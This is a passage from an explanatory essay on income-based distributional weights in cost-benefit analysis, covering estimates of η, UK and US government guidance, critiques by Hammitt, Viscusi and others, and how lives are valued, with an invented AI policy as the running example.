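| UK insurance | 2.19 | −$21.7bn |
| Choices between societies | 1 to over 3 | −$6.0bn to below −$39bn |

Groom and Maddison combined their four estimates, one of them based on demand for consumer goods, with a British estimate based on life satisfaction. The average was about 1.5, and the differences between the five estimates were small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval was 1.44 to 1.61, or 1.36 to 1.83 if the true value differs between methods.

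These intervals understate the real uncertainty. They account for chance errors in the data, but not for the possibility that the constant-elasticity formula used in all five estimates is wrong. Dislike of risk, dislike of uneven spending and dislike of inequality also may not be the same thing. Groom and Maddison quote an earlier study's description of them as "siblings, not triplets".

Experts tend to choose lower numbers. In a survey of more than 200 specialists, the average was about 1.3 and the median was 1. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for the UK government. This is lower than Groom's pooled estimate, partly because they give less weight to evidence from private saving and insurance.

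These differences matter little for the invented policy. Apart from those from the game shows and the questions about transfers, all the estimates here are well above its break-even η of 0.49, so it fails. If its gain were $40bn instead of $12bn, it would break even at an η of about 1.16. It would then pass by $3.3bn at the experts' median of 1 and fail by about $2bn at the 1.26 from the life satisfaction surveys.

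### Hammitt's objection

In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (2026), the economist James Hammitt doubts that any of these methods can measure what the formula requires. He starts from the fact that choices reveal which of two things a person prefers, but not by how much. If someone takes a job at $60,000 over the same job at $50,000, we can infer that the higher salary is better for them, but not whether the extra $10,000 makes a large difference to their life or hardly any.

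Hammitt argues that decisions about risk don't get round this problem, although they seem to. Someone might value a coin toss between $25,000 and $100,000 the same as a certain $50,000. One explanation is that money matters less to them as they get richer, with an η of 1. Another is that every dollar adds the same amount to their wellbeing, so η is 0, but they dislike uncertainty. Both explanations predict the same choices between gambles, so data on gambling or insurance can't settle which is right. The invented policy loses $6bn if η is 1 and gains $7bn if η is 0.

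The same is true of saving. People may spread their spending evenly because extra money does less for them in good years, or because they like a steady life. To estimate η from either kind of choice, economists have to assume that people care only about average wellbeing and have no further dislike of risk or unevenness. Some philosophers and legal scholars, including John Broome and Matthew Adler, defend this assumption for risk. It may well be right, but they have to rely on argument because nobody could observe whether it is true.

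Comparing different people adds another difficulty. If one person is more cautious than another, their utility functions have different shapes, and the analyst has to decide at which incomes the two are equally well off. That choice can change which of them counts as worse off. One common method treats them as equal at a very low income and again at a very high one, which makes the cautious person better off at every income in between. Another treats them as equal at the poverty line, with an extra dollar there worth the same to both, which makes the cautious person worse off at every other income.

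Hammitt concludes that analysts have to choose weights by judgement. This conflicts with Acland and Greenberg's view in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, where they present utility weights as a correction for a bias in willingness to pay. They treat finding the weights as a technical job for economists and think moral judgement is needed only to give the poor extra priority beyond what those weights provide. If Hammitt is right, analysts already make a moral judgement when they choose η.

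His argument about proof is convincing, but it doesn't make every value of η equally reasonable. Hammitt accepts that surveys of life satisfaction can inform the judgement, and nearly everyone thinks that $100 does more for someone who is behind on the rent than for someone with $100,000 in the bank. The judgement also has to be consistent. Hammitt cites Itai Sher (2024), who showed that analysts who weight whatever characteristics seem to deserve it can end up preferring policy A to B, B to C and C to A. To avoid this, analysts have to derive the weights from a single rule that adds up some measure of how everyone is doing.

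### Choosing what to count in

Leaving out the weights and just counting dollars is also a choice, even for an analyst who distrusts all these estimates. Hammitt (2020) shows this in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* with an example of two health policies. In a version with invented numbers, a poorer group would pay $50,000 for an extra year of life, and a richer group would pay $200,000. Policy A gives the poorer group 30 years of life in total, and policy B gives the richer group 20. Either policy costs each group $1m.

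| | Policy A: 30 years to the poorer group | Policy B: 20 years to the richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit in dollars | $1.5m | $4m |
| Cost in dollars | $2m | $2m |
| Net benefit in dollars | −$0.5m | +$2m |
| Benefit in years of life | 30 | 20 |
| Cost in years of life | 25 | 25 |
| Net benefit in years of life | +5 | −5 |

The cost in years of life is the number of years the money is worth to the people who pay it. $1m is worth 20 years to the poorer group and 5 to the richer group. B passes and A fails when costs and benefits are counted in dollars. Counting them in years of life reverses both results, although the policies and everyone's preferences are the same.

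Changing the unit has the same effect as adding weights. Counting benefits in years of life values a year equally for everyone, so a dollar to the poorer group counts four times as much as a dollar to the richer group. If benefits are counted in dollars, a dollar has the same value for everyone, and a year of the richer group's life counts four times as much as a year of the poorer group's. Hammitt sees one advantage in using dollars, which is that the winners can give the losers money but can't give them health. This is an advantage only if someone might actually make the payment.

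The uncertainty argument against weights therefore applies to equal weights too. Anyone who reads the unweighted +$7bn as an improvement in people's lives is assuming that η is 0. That assumption is no more objective than an η of 1.3, and less of the evidence supports it.

### People with the same income and different needs

An analyst who is confident about η can still get the weights wrong by using the wrong measure of income. Official statistics usually record household income before tax and government benefits, but people live on what they have afterwards. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) points out that pre-tax figures make weights too high for poorer people and too low for richer ones. Suppose people in the invented policy's lower-income group have $30,000 to spend after tax and benefits, and those in the higher-income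 group have $110,000. At η = 1, the first group's weight falls from 2 to 1.67, and the second group's rises from 0.33 to 0.45. The policy still fails, but by $2.9bn instead of $6bn, and the break-even η rises from 0.49 to 0.67.

Household size also matters. A person living alone on $50,000 is much better off than a family of four on the same income, but not four times better off, because the family shares a kitchen and a heating bill. A common rule is to divide household income by the square root of the number of people. By that rule, each member of the family lives as well as a single person on $25,000, so at η = 1 each member's weight should be 2 instead of 1. Ignoring household size puts groups with large families at a disadvantage. Equitable Growth gives the example of Hispanic Americans, whose households average 0.85 more members than those of other Americans. Layard and colleagues did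 not adjust for household size when they estimated η, reasoning that people choose whether to have children.

Sorting people into income bins can also bias the result. Weights fall steeply at low incomes and then level off, so the weight at the middle of a bin is lower than the average weight of the people in it. For a bin from $20,000 to $50,000 at η = 1, the weight at the middle income is 1.43, but the average weight is 1.53 if incomes are spread evenly across the bin.

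At very low and very high incomes, the formula produces weights that few people would defend. At η = 1.3, someone on $1,000 has a weight of 162, so a few people with almost no recorded income, including students and business owners having a bad year, could determine the result of the whole analysis. Equitable Growth recommends limiting weights to between 0.2 and 5, which affects people with less than about $14,000 or more than about $140,000 after tax and benefits. It admits that the limits are arbitrary, but economists know little about the value of money at incomes outside that range.

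The lower limit could matter a great deal for AI, because much of the profit may go to very rich shareholders. At η = 1.3, a $1bn gain to people on $5m a year counts as $2.5m. With a minimum weight of 0.2, it counts as $200m, 80 times as much. Analysts who apply the limit should therefore also report the result without it.

Health also changes what money is worth, but researchers disagree about the direction. Hammitt thinks an extra dollar does less for someone in poor health, if insurance covers the medical bills, because illness limits what people can enjoy. He cites several studies that support this. But Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2025), in *Income–Well-Being Gradient in Sickness and Health*, compared the same Germans in sick and healthy years and found that extra income raised their life satisfaction more when they were sick.

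Hammitt expects weights to be somewhat lower for older people than for younger people with the same income, since older people have fewer years left to spend the money and are less likely to be supporting children. The retired translator and the 45-year-old with two teenagers may both have $25,000 a year, but the 45-year-old has more to lose if AI takes away the work. In practice, Hammitt suggests basing weights only on characteristics that an analyst can readily observe. Measuring how well each person turns money into wellbeing would be hopeless, because nobody could rule out Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary person who gets so much wellbeing from every dollar that everyone else's money should go to them.

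## How governments have used weights, and what went wrong

Governments that weight costs and benefits do so by income, sometimes adjusted for household size, because income is easier to observe than health or need. The UK has recommended weights since 2003, and the US allowed them for fifteen months between 2023 and 2025. Officials in both countries rarely used them. The few attempts exposed problems that are hard to see from the weighting formula.

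### The British rule

British officials appraise policies with a Treasury guide called the Green Book. The current edition, the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), covers regulations as well as public spending, so it would apply to a law on AI. Weighting takes four steps:

1. Adjust each household's income for the number of adults and children in it.
2. Find the median adjusted income for the whole country and for each group the policy affects.
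3. Divide the national median by the group's median and raise the result to the power 1.3. This is the group's weight.
4. Multiply the group's gain or loss by its weight, and show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones.

The 1.3 is η, which the Treasury took from a review of international evidence. If the incomes in the invented policy are already adjusted for household size, an official would report a gain of $7bn without weights and a loss of $9.4bn with them.

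Ministers then have two opposite answers. The guidance asks for a "balanced judgement" that also considers risk, the cost to the public finances and effects that nobody can put a price on. That is reasonable, but a minister who already likes the policy can quote only the first number.

Officials often don't know a group's median income exactly, so the guidance suggests testing a range. If the lower-income group's median were between $22,000 and $28,000, its weight would be between 2.1 and 2.9, and the policy would lose between $7.7bn and $11.7bn. The policy fails throughout the range, so better income data wouldn't change the decision.

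Officials don't have to do this for every policy. If a policy affects different groups in much the same way, they can say so in a sentence or two. They count only effects on UK residents, so a call centre worker in Manila who lost a job because of a British AI policy would have a weight of zero.

### Fifteen months of weights in the United States

US agencies have to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, following guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called Circular A-4. The 2003 version encouraged agencies to describe who gains and who loses but didn't mention weights. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced it with a version that let agencies weight costs and benefits by income.

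The formula was the same as the British one, except that the default η was 1.4. A dollar to a household on half the median income could therefore count as $2.64. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights, but under the final version, they were not to apply them to their standard values for reducing the risk of death.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to final rules from 1 January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal that January, and OMB restored the 2003 version on 12 February. Agencies could therefore use the weights in final rules for six weeks. In April 2025, OMB also withdrew the 2023 version of Circular A-94, its guidance on analysing other government programmes, which contained the same formula.

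OMB does not seem to have replaced the restored version of Circular A-4. The memoranda it had issued by late June 2026 include new discount rates for Circular A-94 but no new Circular A-4. Some critics want OMB to require less analysis. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a proposal by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center to exempt tax and transfer rules from the cost-benefit requirement.

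At least one agency used the weights before OMB withdrew them. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule on asbestos testing for cosmetics that contain talc, and included a weighted analysis in an appendix. Equitable Growth describes it as the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The withdrawal came about seven weeks after the proposal.

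### Five analyses out of 907

When OMB introduced its weights, it said the UK had used weighted analysis "for two decades". The British guidance was that old, but British officials had mostly ignored it. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) looked at 907 cost-benefit analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020.

| | US | UK | EU |
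|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analyses | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Discussed effects on a group such as poorer households | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Calculated a group's net benefit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The five weighted analyses are about 1% of the British total, although under the Green Book in force at the time, officials were supposed to justify leaving weights out. All five came from the department responsible for business and energy. Two were about subsidies for poorer households' energy bills, two about raising the minimum wage, and one about making homes more energy-efficient.

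The analyses were also incomplete. The 2018 analysis of energy subsidies gave a weight of 5.3 to the poorest tenth of households and 0.3 to the richest tenth, but Cecot and colleagues found no analysis of who paid for the subsidies. The energy efficiency analysis didn't include the weights it used.

The minimum wage analyses weighted the gains to workers but not the costs to businesses. In 2019, this turned a £709 million cost to businesses into a £922 million benefit to workers. But the businesses' owners or customers bear those costs. Weighting the costs too would have made the policy look better if they fell on rich owners, and worse if they fell on poor customers through higher prices. The analyses also assumed that the higher wage would eliminate hardly any jobs. In 2019, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs.

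The review leaves out taxes and public spending, where British officials may use weights more often. The researchers searched the British and EU documents for the words "distributional" and "equality", so they could have missed an analysis that used neither. They checked 20 of the documents they had set aside, chosen at random, and found no such analysis. They also looked at US analyses from the first two years of the Biden administration, before the new circular. Agencies wrote more about fairness in those years, but still didn't calculate the net benefit for any group.

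Cecot and colleagues suggest several reasons for the neglect. Officials may lack data on who gains and loses, assume the differences are small, or think it isn't their place to judge between rich and poor. Politicians may not want to publish a table showing that their policy hurts poorer people. Governments also learn little from each other, as OMB's mistake about British practice shows. A data problem would be the easiest to fix, and the researchers want governments to pay for studies of how particular regulations affect different groups.

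None of the British or American weighted analyses described here is about AI. The review ends in 2020, so it can't show whether any government has since weighted an appraisal of AI regulation. The EU, for example, didn't propose its AI Act until 2021. The closest precedents are the minimum wage analyses, since a policy on AI in the workplace could also move money between employers and workers. An official who copied their method would weight the workers' losses and count the owners' gains in full.

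### Five households that decide the result

The British weights went no higher than 5.3 because officials averaged incomes across a tenth of the population. When analysts weight households individually, a household's weight approaches infinity as its income approaches zero. Weights meant to help poor people in general can then let a handful of households determine the answer for everyone, a problem Hahn and Muller (2023) call the "dictator paradox" in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*.

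Hahn and Muller tested this on a proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency to lower the limit for fine particles in the air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. They used income data for about 242,000 households in 51 counties where the air was dirtier than the proposed limit. The benefit they measured was the prevention of deaths through cleaner air. They calculated its worth using the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death, and adjusted that value for each household's income. They divided the costs equally per person.

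Without weights, the rule had benefits of $468 million and costs of $74 million, for a net benefit of $394 million. With weights at an η of 1.4, it had a net loss of $11.6 billion, about $7 billion of which came from five households with almost no income.

Weighted costs grew much faster than weighted benefits because the cost per person was the same at every income, while the benefit was smaller for poorer people. At an η of 1.4, a household with a thousandth of the median income has a weight of about 15,800, so its cost counts 15,800 times as much as a median household's. Its benefit is much smaller before weighting, because Hahn and Muller assume that people with 1% less income will pay 0.7% less to reduce a risk of death. After weighting, the benefit counts only about 126 times as much as a median household's. A rule whose benefits are six times its costs for the median household therefore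 has costs about 21 times its benefits for this household.

The circular's instruction not to weight the value of reducing deaths wouldn't have helped. With a single, unweighted value of life for everyone, the benefits would have been $441 million, while the weighted costs were $12.4 billion.

The result also depended on who paid. When Hahn and Muller divided the costs in proportion to income, the rule passed the weighted test by $688 million. When they kept that division but made every household pay a minimum amount, the rule failed once the minimum reached $17 a year. They note that economists don't know much about who really pays for many environmental rules. The estimate was also very imprecise. Across 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was $51.4 billion, more than four times the estimated loss.

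If a family really lived on $70 a year, taking more than $100 from it for cleaner air would be a disaster, as the formula implies. But hardly any American family lives on so little, even if it reports such an income in a bad year. Hahn and Muller accept that measuring spending instead might give less dramatic results. The paradox is therefore largely a problem with the data, but the formula magnifies an error in five households' incomes so much that it outweighs the data on the other 242,000.

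A limit on the weights prevents this. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one in 2024, when it told its analysts to treat the poorest 5% of households as if they had the income of a household at the 5th percentile. Equitable Growth recommends a maximum weight of 5, which would have kept the weighted costs of the fine-particle rule to $370 million or less. Hahn and Muller object that such limits look arbitrary. They are right, but a limit of 5 is much easier to defend than a weight of 15,800 that comes from a misleading survey answer.

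### Results that depend on the groups

Averaging incomes across larger groups also removes the extreme weights, but the result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Hahn and Muller repeated their analysis with households sorted into four income groups, then two.

| How they grouped the households | Weighted benefits | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Each household separately | $750m | −$11,600m |
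| Four income groups | $587m | +$436m |
| Two income groups | $503m | +$400m |

The air, the costs and the households had not changed. Without weights, the net benefit stayed between $394 million and $425 million regardless of the grouping.

The same thing can happen without any extreme incomes. Suppose that half the lower-income group in the invented policy lives on $10,000 and the other half on $40,000, and that each half bears half the $5bn loss. The average income is still $25,000. With an η of 1.3, an analyst who applies a single weight based on that average gets a weighted loss of $12.3bn. If the analyst instead weights the halves separately, the poorer half gets a weight of 8.1 and the other half 1.3, and the weighted loss rises to $23.6bn.

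Smaller groups give more accurate results if the income data are good, because averaging over a larger group hides the losses of the people who are hurt most. If the data are bad, errors affect the results more when the groups are small. OMB advised agencies to choose a level of detail that suited the context, so an agency could try several groupings and publish the one it liked. A fixed rule, such as always dividing the population into tenths, would make this harder.

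### Viscusi's case against the American weights

The economist Kip Viscusi, one of eight experts who reviewed the draft circular for OMB, opposed the weights and predicted that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove them. As part of his case, he calculated that with a median household income of $75,000, the formula would count a dollar as $4.66 for a household on $25,000, about 10 cents for one on $400,000, and less than 3 cents for one on $1 million. Biden had promised not to raise income taxes on households below $400,000. Viscusi asked why a government that wouldn't tax these households more would ignore nine-tenths of what they were willing to pay for a benefit.

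His examples about houses are harder to dismiss. If a household on $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000, the weights make it worthwhile to spend up to $116,400 to protect the house. The owner would much rather have $70,000 in cash, which would also save whoever pays about $46,000. That depends on somebody offering the cash, but it shows that protecting poor people's property can be a wasteful way to help them.

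The weights can also make a household's protection depend on how rich its neighbours are. Suppose a flood wall would save two $50,000 houses, each owned by a household with an income of $50,000. With the American weights, the wall is worth $176,400. If one of the houses were instead worth $400,000 and owned by a household with an income of $400,000, the wall would be worth only $126,600, although it would protect more than four times as much property. The poorer household could miss out on the wall because a rich family moved in next door. Without the weights, the wall is worth $100,000 if both households are poorer and $450,000 if one is rich, which creates the opposite problem: a poorer household has a better chance of protection if it has rich neighbours.

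Viscusi also criticises the choice of 1.4 for η. OMB said it had considered six kinds of evidence but didn't explain how it combined them, so nobody else could repeat the calculation. Lowering η to 1 would cut the weight for a household on $25,000 from 4.66 to 3. He thinks courts might reject rules that rely on the weights, since a federal appeals court once overturned an energy regulation partly because OMB hadn't explained its discount rate.

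Viscusi's broadest objection is that officials, rather than elected politicians, decided whom to favour. Congress votes on taxes and benefits, but officials put these weights in the footnotes of a guidance document. He would have agencies report the effects on each income group in a standard format and leave the decision to politicians. He believes weights should reflect what society wants and sees no evidence that these did.

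Nobody voted for equal weights either, so they don't clearly pass that last test. His complaint about transparency is stronger, and OMB could have answered it by publishing its calculation. The British practice of showing both results also partly meets his objection, because politicians can see what the weights do and reject them.

Other specialists shared his doubts. Fifteen former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and editors of its journal told OMB that agencies mostly lacked "the experience or tools" for weighting. But some who opposed the weights did not oppose the new circular as a whole. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026), by another of the eight reviewers, supports revising the circular, with some caveats.

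### Acland's reply

Daniel Acland, who worked on the FDA's weighted analysis and wrote the November 2025 Equitable Growth report, responds mainly by showing that the analysis can be done. Agencies rarely know how much each household gains or loses, so Acland looks for survey data on similar households and for a measure that is probably proportional to the gain or loss, such as how much talcum powder a household buys. The analyst multiplies each household's purchases by its weight, adds the results, and divides by total purchases to get a single weight for the whole cost.

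For example, suppose one household has a weight of 2 and buys three bottles, and another has a weight of 0.5 and buys one. The combined weight is (2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 4, or about 1.6, so a price increase totaling $1 million counts as about $1.6 million.

In the talc analysis, the combined weight was 1.4 for consumers' benefits and nearly 2 for their costs. The same consumers gained and lost, but those who paid the most tended to be poorer than those who gained the most. If a rule with these weights brought consumers $10 million in benefits and $9 million in costs, it would pass without the weights and fail with them. Weights can therefore change the result even when the same population pays and benefits, a case in which critics sometimes say they are unnecessary.

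Weights also mattered less than Acland had expected for a proposed rule to protect workers from heat. Weighting raised the benefits from $9.2 billion to $9.4 billion and lowered the costs from $7.8 billion to $7.3 billion. Workers in hot jobs were not especially poor once Acland counted the rest of their household's income, and consumers would pay much of the cost. The extreme weights in Viscusi's examples apply to policies that affect only rich or only poor people, but many regulations affect people with a mixture of incomes.

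Acland gave costs to the owners of cosmetics firms a combined weight of 1.03, almost the same as for someone on the median income. Households that owned shares directly had a weight of 0.45, but the combined figure was higher because nonprofit organisations hold almost 40% of US shares, and Acland assumed that their work benefits the whole population equally. That assumption is generous, since much of the nonprofits' money belongs to university endowments. If AI companies had the same mix of owners, a rise in their profits would get a weight of about 1. The result would apply poorly to an AI company owned mostly by its founders and a few private investors.

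The report is less convincing about a proposed rule to raise pay for teachers in Head Start, a federal programme for young children from poor families. Without weights, teachers would gain $1.18 billion and taxpayers would pay $1.89 billion. Equitable Growth concludes that the rule breaks even with weights, because the teachers' gain counts as $0.98 billion and the taxpayers' cost as $0.96 billion. But the report gives teachers a weight of 0.713, which makes their gain $0.84 billion, so the weighted cost still exceeds the benefit by about $0.12 billion. A benefit to the children of only about $29 million would make up the difference, because their families have a weight of more than 4.

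Acland's work counters the claim that agencies can't weight benefits by who receives them, though somebody still has to use judgement to choose η, the limits on the weights and a stand-in for each household's gain or loss. Household data corrected Acland's mistaken idea of how well off Head Start teachers were, which is a good reason to do the calculation even if you distrust the final number.

### Weights that change with the government

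The American weights lasted for part of one presidency, as Viscusi had predicted. An agency applying each version of the guidance to the hypothetical policy would have changed its answer twice in fifteen months.

| Guidance | η | Net benefit of the invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| US, before November 2023 | No weights | +$7.0bn |
| US, November 2023 to February 2025 | 1.4, optional | −$10.6bn |
| US, after February 2025 | No weights | +$7.0bn |
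| UK, 2026 | 1.3, shown beside the unweighted result | +$7.0bn and −$9.4bn |

Elected governments are entitled to change their minds about inequality, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre, or a worker deciding whether to retrain, has to plan for much longer than fifteen months. If the case for an AI rule depends on the weights, the next administration can reverse the rule without any new evidence about AI. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing the break-even η, which for the invented policy is 0.49 under any administration. Each administration would then have to defend its own position on whether the true η is higher or lower.

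The British weights have survived several changes of government since 2003. This may be because officials must also show the unweighted result, so a government that dislikes the weights can ignore them without abolishing them. It may also be because officials used the weights in only five of 489 analyses, which gave opponents little reason to fight them.

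## Whether a life saved should count the same at every income

American agencies could weight costs and benefits by income, but they had to leave their standard value of a life unweighted. This exception makes sense because a standard value already favours poorer people, and an agency that also weighted it by income would count a poor person's life as worth several times a rich person's.

### The price of a small risk

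The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, because nobody can name a sensible price for avoiding certain death. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

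Agencies usually infer the value of a statistical life from wages. *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, by the law professor Hemel (2022), gives an example in which loggers face a 0.1% risk of dying at work each year and roofers a 0.05% risk. If loggers earn $5,000 more for otherwise similar work, they accept that sum for an extra risk of 0.05%, which implies $10 million per life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

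Richer people pay more for the same safety because each dollar matters less to them. Suppose two people value being alive equally and η is 1. A dollar is then worth six times as much to the one earning $25,000 as to the one earning $150,000, so the richer person will pay six times as much to avoid the same risk.

Real differences may be smaller or larger. Economists measure them by income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1%. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* puts it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the US and just above 1 elsewhere. Masterman and Viscusi found a similar split in surveys, about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. But Hemel cites a study of American workers that found 2.24 near the bottom of the income range and 1.23 near the top. The Department of Transportation has assumed 1 since 2013,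 but uses it only to raise its single value as the country gets richer.

### One safety rule, four answers

Suppose a government is considering whether to require every new car to have an AI system that wakes drivers who are falling asleep. The system adds $90 to the price of a car and cuts the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Four million buyers earn $25,000 and one million earn $150,000, so the rule would save 40 lives in the poorer group and 10 in the richer one.

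Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million at the median income of $50,000 and rises in proportion to income. It is then $5 million for the poorer buyers and $30 million for the richer ones, and it also averages $10 million across all five million buyers. A poorer buyer would pay $50 for the system and a richer buyer $300. With η at 1, the utility weights are 2 for the poorer buyers and one-third for the richer ones.

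| How the analyst values lives | Poorer buyers | Richer buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-specific values, no weights | −$160m | +$210m | +$50m |
| Income-specific values, utility weights | −$320m | +$70m | −$250m |
| One average value, no weights | +$40m | +$10m | +$50m |
| One average value, utility weights | +$80m | +$3m | +$83m |

In the first row, each poorer buyer loses $40 and each richer buyer gains $210. The weights in the second row double the poorer buyers' loss and cut the richer buyers' gain to a third, so the rule fails.

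Using the average value makes the system seem to be worth $100 to every buyer, instead of $50 to a poorer buyer and $300 to a richer one. That is the same as multiplying the poorer buyer's value by 2 and the richer buyer's by one-third, so the average implicitly applies utility weights. The IPCC calls an average of this kind "equity adjusted" and notes that it implies income weights with an elasticity of 1.

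But the hidden weights apply only to lives. The $90 still counts as $90 whoever pays it, whereas the second row counts it as $180 for a poorer buyer and $30 for a richer one, so the rule passes with an average value and fails with consistent weights. The unweighted totals in the first and third rows match because everyone gets the same reduction in risk. If the system saved mostly richer drivers, income-specific values would give the larger total.

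The last row applies the weights twice. A poorer buyer's life counts as $20 million and a richer buyer's as $3.3 million, a ratio of six to one. At the American η of 1.4, the ratio would be about twelve to one. An agency that followed the American circular would have weighted the $90 but not the $10 million, which at η = 1 gives the same answer as the second row.

Even the second row counts lives equally only because the two elasticities match. If η is 1.3 and the value of a statistical life has an income elasticity of 0.6, the weights more than cancel the difference in willingness to pay, and a poorer buyer's life counts 3.5 times as much as a richer buyer's. An analyst who wants lives to count equally has to check that the elasticities match.

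### Who pays for the safety

Using the average value, the analysis shows a $40 million gain for poorer buyers, but they lose $160 million when the benefit is measured by what it is worth to them. Each of them has to pay $90 for something they value at $50, and might have preferred to spend the money on repairing their brakes. In *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein (2013) calls cases in which people pay for their own protection the "Easy Cases", and argues that forcing people to buy protection they don't think is worth the money hardly helps them.

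Hemel tried all four treatments on a 2014 American rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The cameras help drivers avoid reversing over people, many of them children, and the government expected them to save 13 to 15 lives a year and prevent many injuries. Hemel assumed that buyers paid for the cameras and that the value of a life rose in proportion to income. With a middle estimate of the cost, the net benefits were:

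| | Income-specific values | One average value |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | −$9m | −$37m |
| Utility weights | −$204m | +$56m |

The weighted figures are in dollars to a household on the average income. For a rule of this size, the choice of value hardly matters unless weights are applied, in which case it reverses the answer. The rule then passes under the combination that sounds kindest to poor people, even though they would lose from it.

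This argument depends on poorer people wanting less safety, and some evidence suggests they don't. Hemel cites Jeremy Horpedahl, who found that in American surveys from 1981 to 2002, people on lower incomes often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than people on higher incomes. They may not have expected to pay for it, but an agency that plans to spare poor buyers a safety rule should probably first ask some of them whether they want it.

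The case for an average value is much stronger when somebody else pays. Suppose the government buys the $90 system for drivers out of taxes on the rich. If it used income-specific values without weights, it would buy the system for a richer driver but not for a poorer one, whose benefit is valued at only $50. If it used the average value, it would buy the system for both. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, concludes that a uniform value is very likely to help poor people when the government subsidises safety, but that for regulations the answer depends on who bears the costs.

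Hemel defends the current American practice of one value and no weights, mainly on practical grounds. Accurate income-specific values for the richest 1% would be 9 to 18 times those for everyone else, and a government that published them would be telling most people that their lives were worth less. Agencies would also need to know much more about who gains and who pays. These are good reasons to keep a single value in official guidance, but they don't help the buyer who has to come up with $90. An agency could keep the single value and also report whether the people paying for a rule would choose to buy what it provides.

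### The row over the 1995 climate report

Countries clashed over this question when the IPCC was preparing its second report. A team that included the economist David Pearce estimated the damage from climate change and valued lives by what people in each country would pay to avoid risk. The values ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones, the journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995). India's environment minister called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the team's chapter and asked for a common value, preferably the higher one.

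David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. Times Higher Education quotes his defence that it "simply says that people value risks differently" and that income affects how they value them. This was correct as a description of willingness to pay.

The choice of how to value lives seemed to matter a great deal. Lean (1995) reported in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* the chapter's estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cost 1.5% to 2% of the world economy, which some estimates put below the cost of cutting emissions. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, the team would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had valued all lives equally. But David Pearce said averaging the values would change little.

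Both claims could be true, because they may refer to different common values. If nine people die in poor countries and one in a rich country, the chapter's lowest and highest values give a total of $2.4 million. Using the average value across those ten people leaves the total unchanged, while using the rich-country value for all of them raises it to $15 million. Lean also mentions estimates of damage as high as a quarter of the world's wealth, but those included factors the chapter had left out, so they don't show how much the value of life mattered.

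The defence from willingness to pay is also weak here because other people's emissions were imposing the risk. What a farmer in Bihar could afford to pay to stop them is a poor measure of the harm. The chapter acknowledged that weights inversely related to income would make its values effectively equal across countries, so adding them to its method could have given the delegates most of what they wanted. The panel later favoured a common value. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says the third report had recommended uniform values, and the third report cites an estimate of about €1 million for the world average, far below the figure the delegates had hoped for.

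### A method that keeps the weights visible

Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2024), in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, propose a method that avoids hidden and double weights. The analyst starts with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, split by income and age. If it used one value of life for everybody, the analyst replaces that value with ones that vary by income and age. The analyst then multiplies each group's net benefit by a utility weight, with η set at 1.5. In a typical low-income country, the weight is 3.4 for the poorest fifth and 0.2 for the richest fifth. In a typical high-income country, the weights are 3.3 and 0.3.

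The analyst can then add priority weights, which here depend on people's income, health and expected length of life. How much priority to give is an ethical choice, so Ferranna and colleagues calculate results for several levels and leave the decision to policymakers.

They illustrate the method with four invented policies in a low-income country of 30 million people. Each policy costs $100 million and saves 300 people under 20. The money value of saving one of them is $185,100 in the poorest fifth and about $1.3 million in the richest.

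| Policy | Who is saved | Who pays | No weights | Utility weights | With some priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal numbers from each fifth | Everyone equally | +$67.8m | −$8.9m | −$43.6m |
| B | Equal numbers from each fifth | In proportion to income | +$67.8m | +$51.0m | +$70.8m |
| C | Mostly poorer people | Everyone equally | +$17.1m | +$9.5m | +$10.1m |
| D | Mostly poorer people | In proportion to income | +$17.1m | +$69.4m | +$124.5m |

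Without weights, A and B come first because they save more children from rich families, and it makes no difference who pays. With a single value for all young people, the four policies would tie. Utility weights put D first and reject A, which charges the poorest families as much as the richest.

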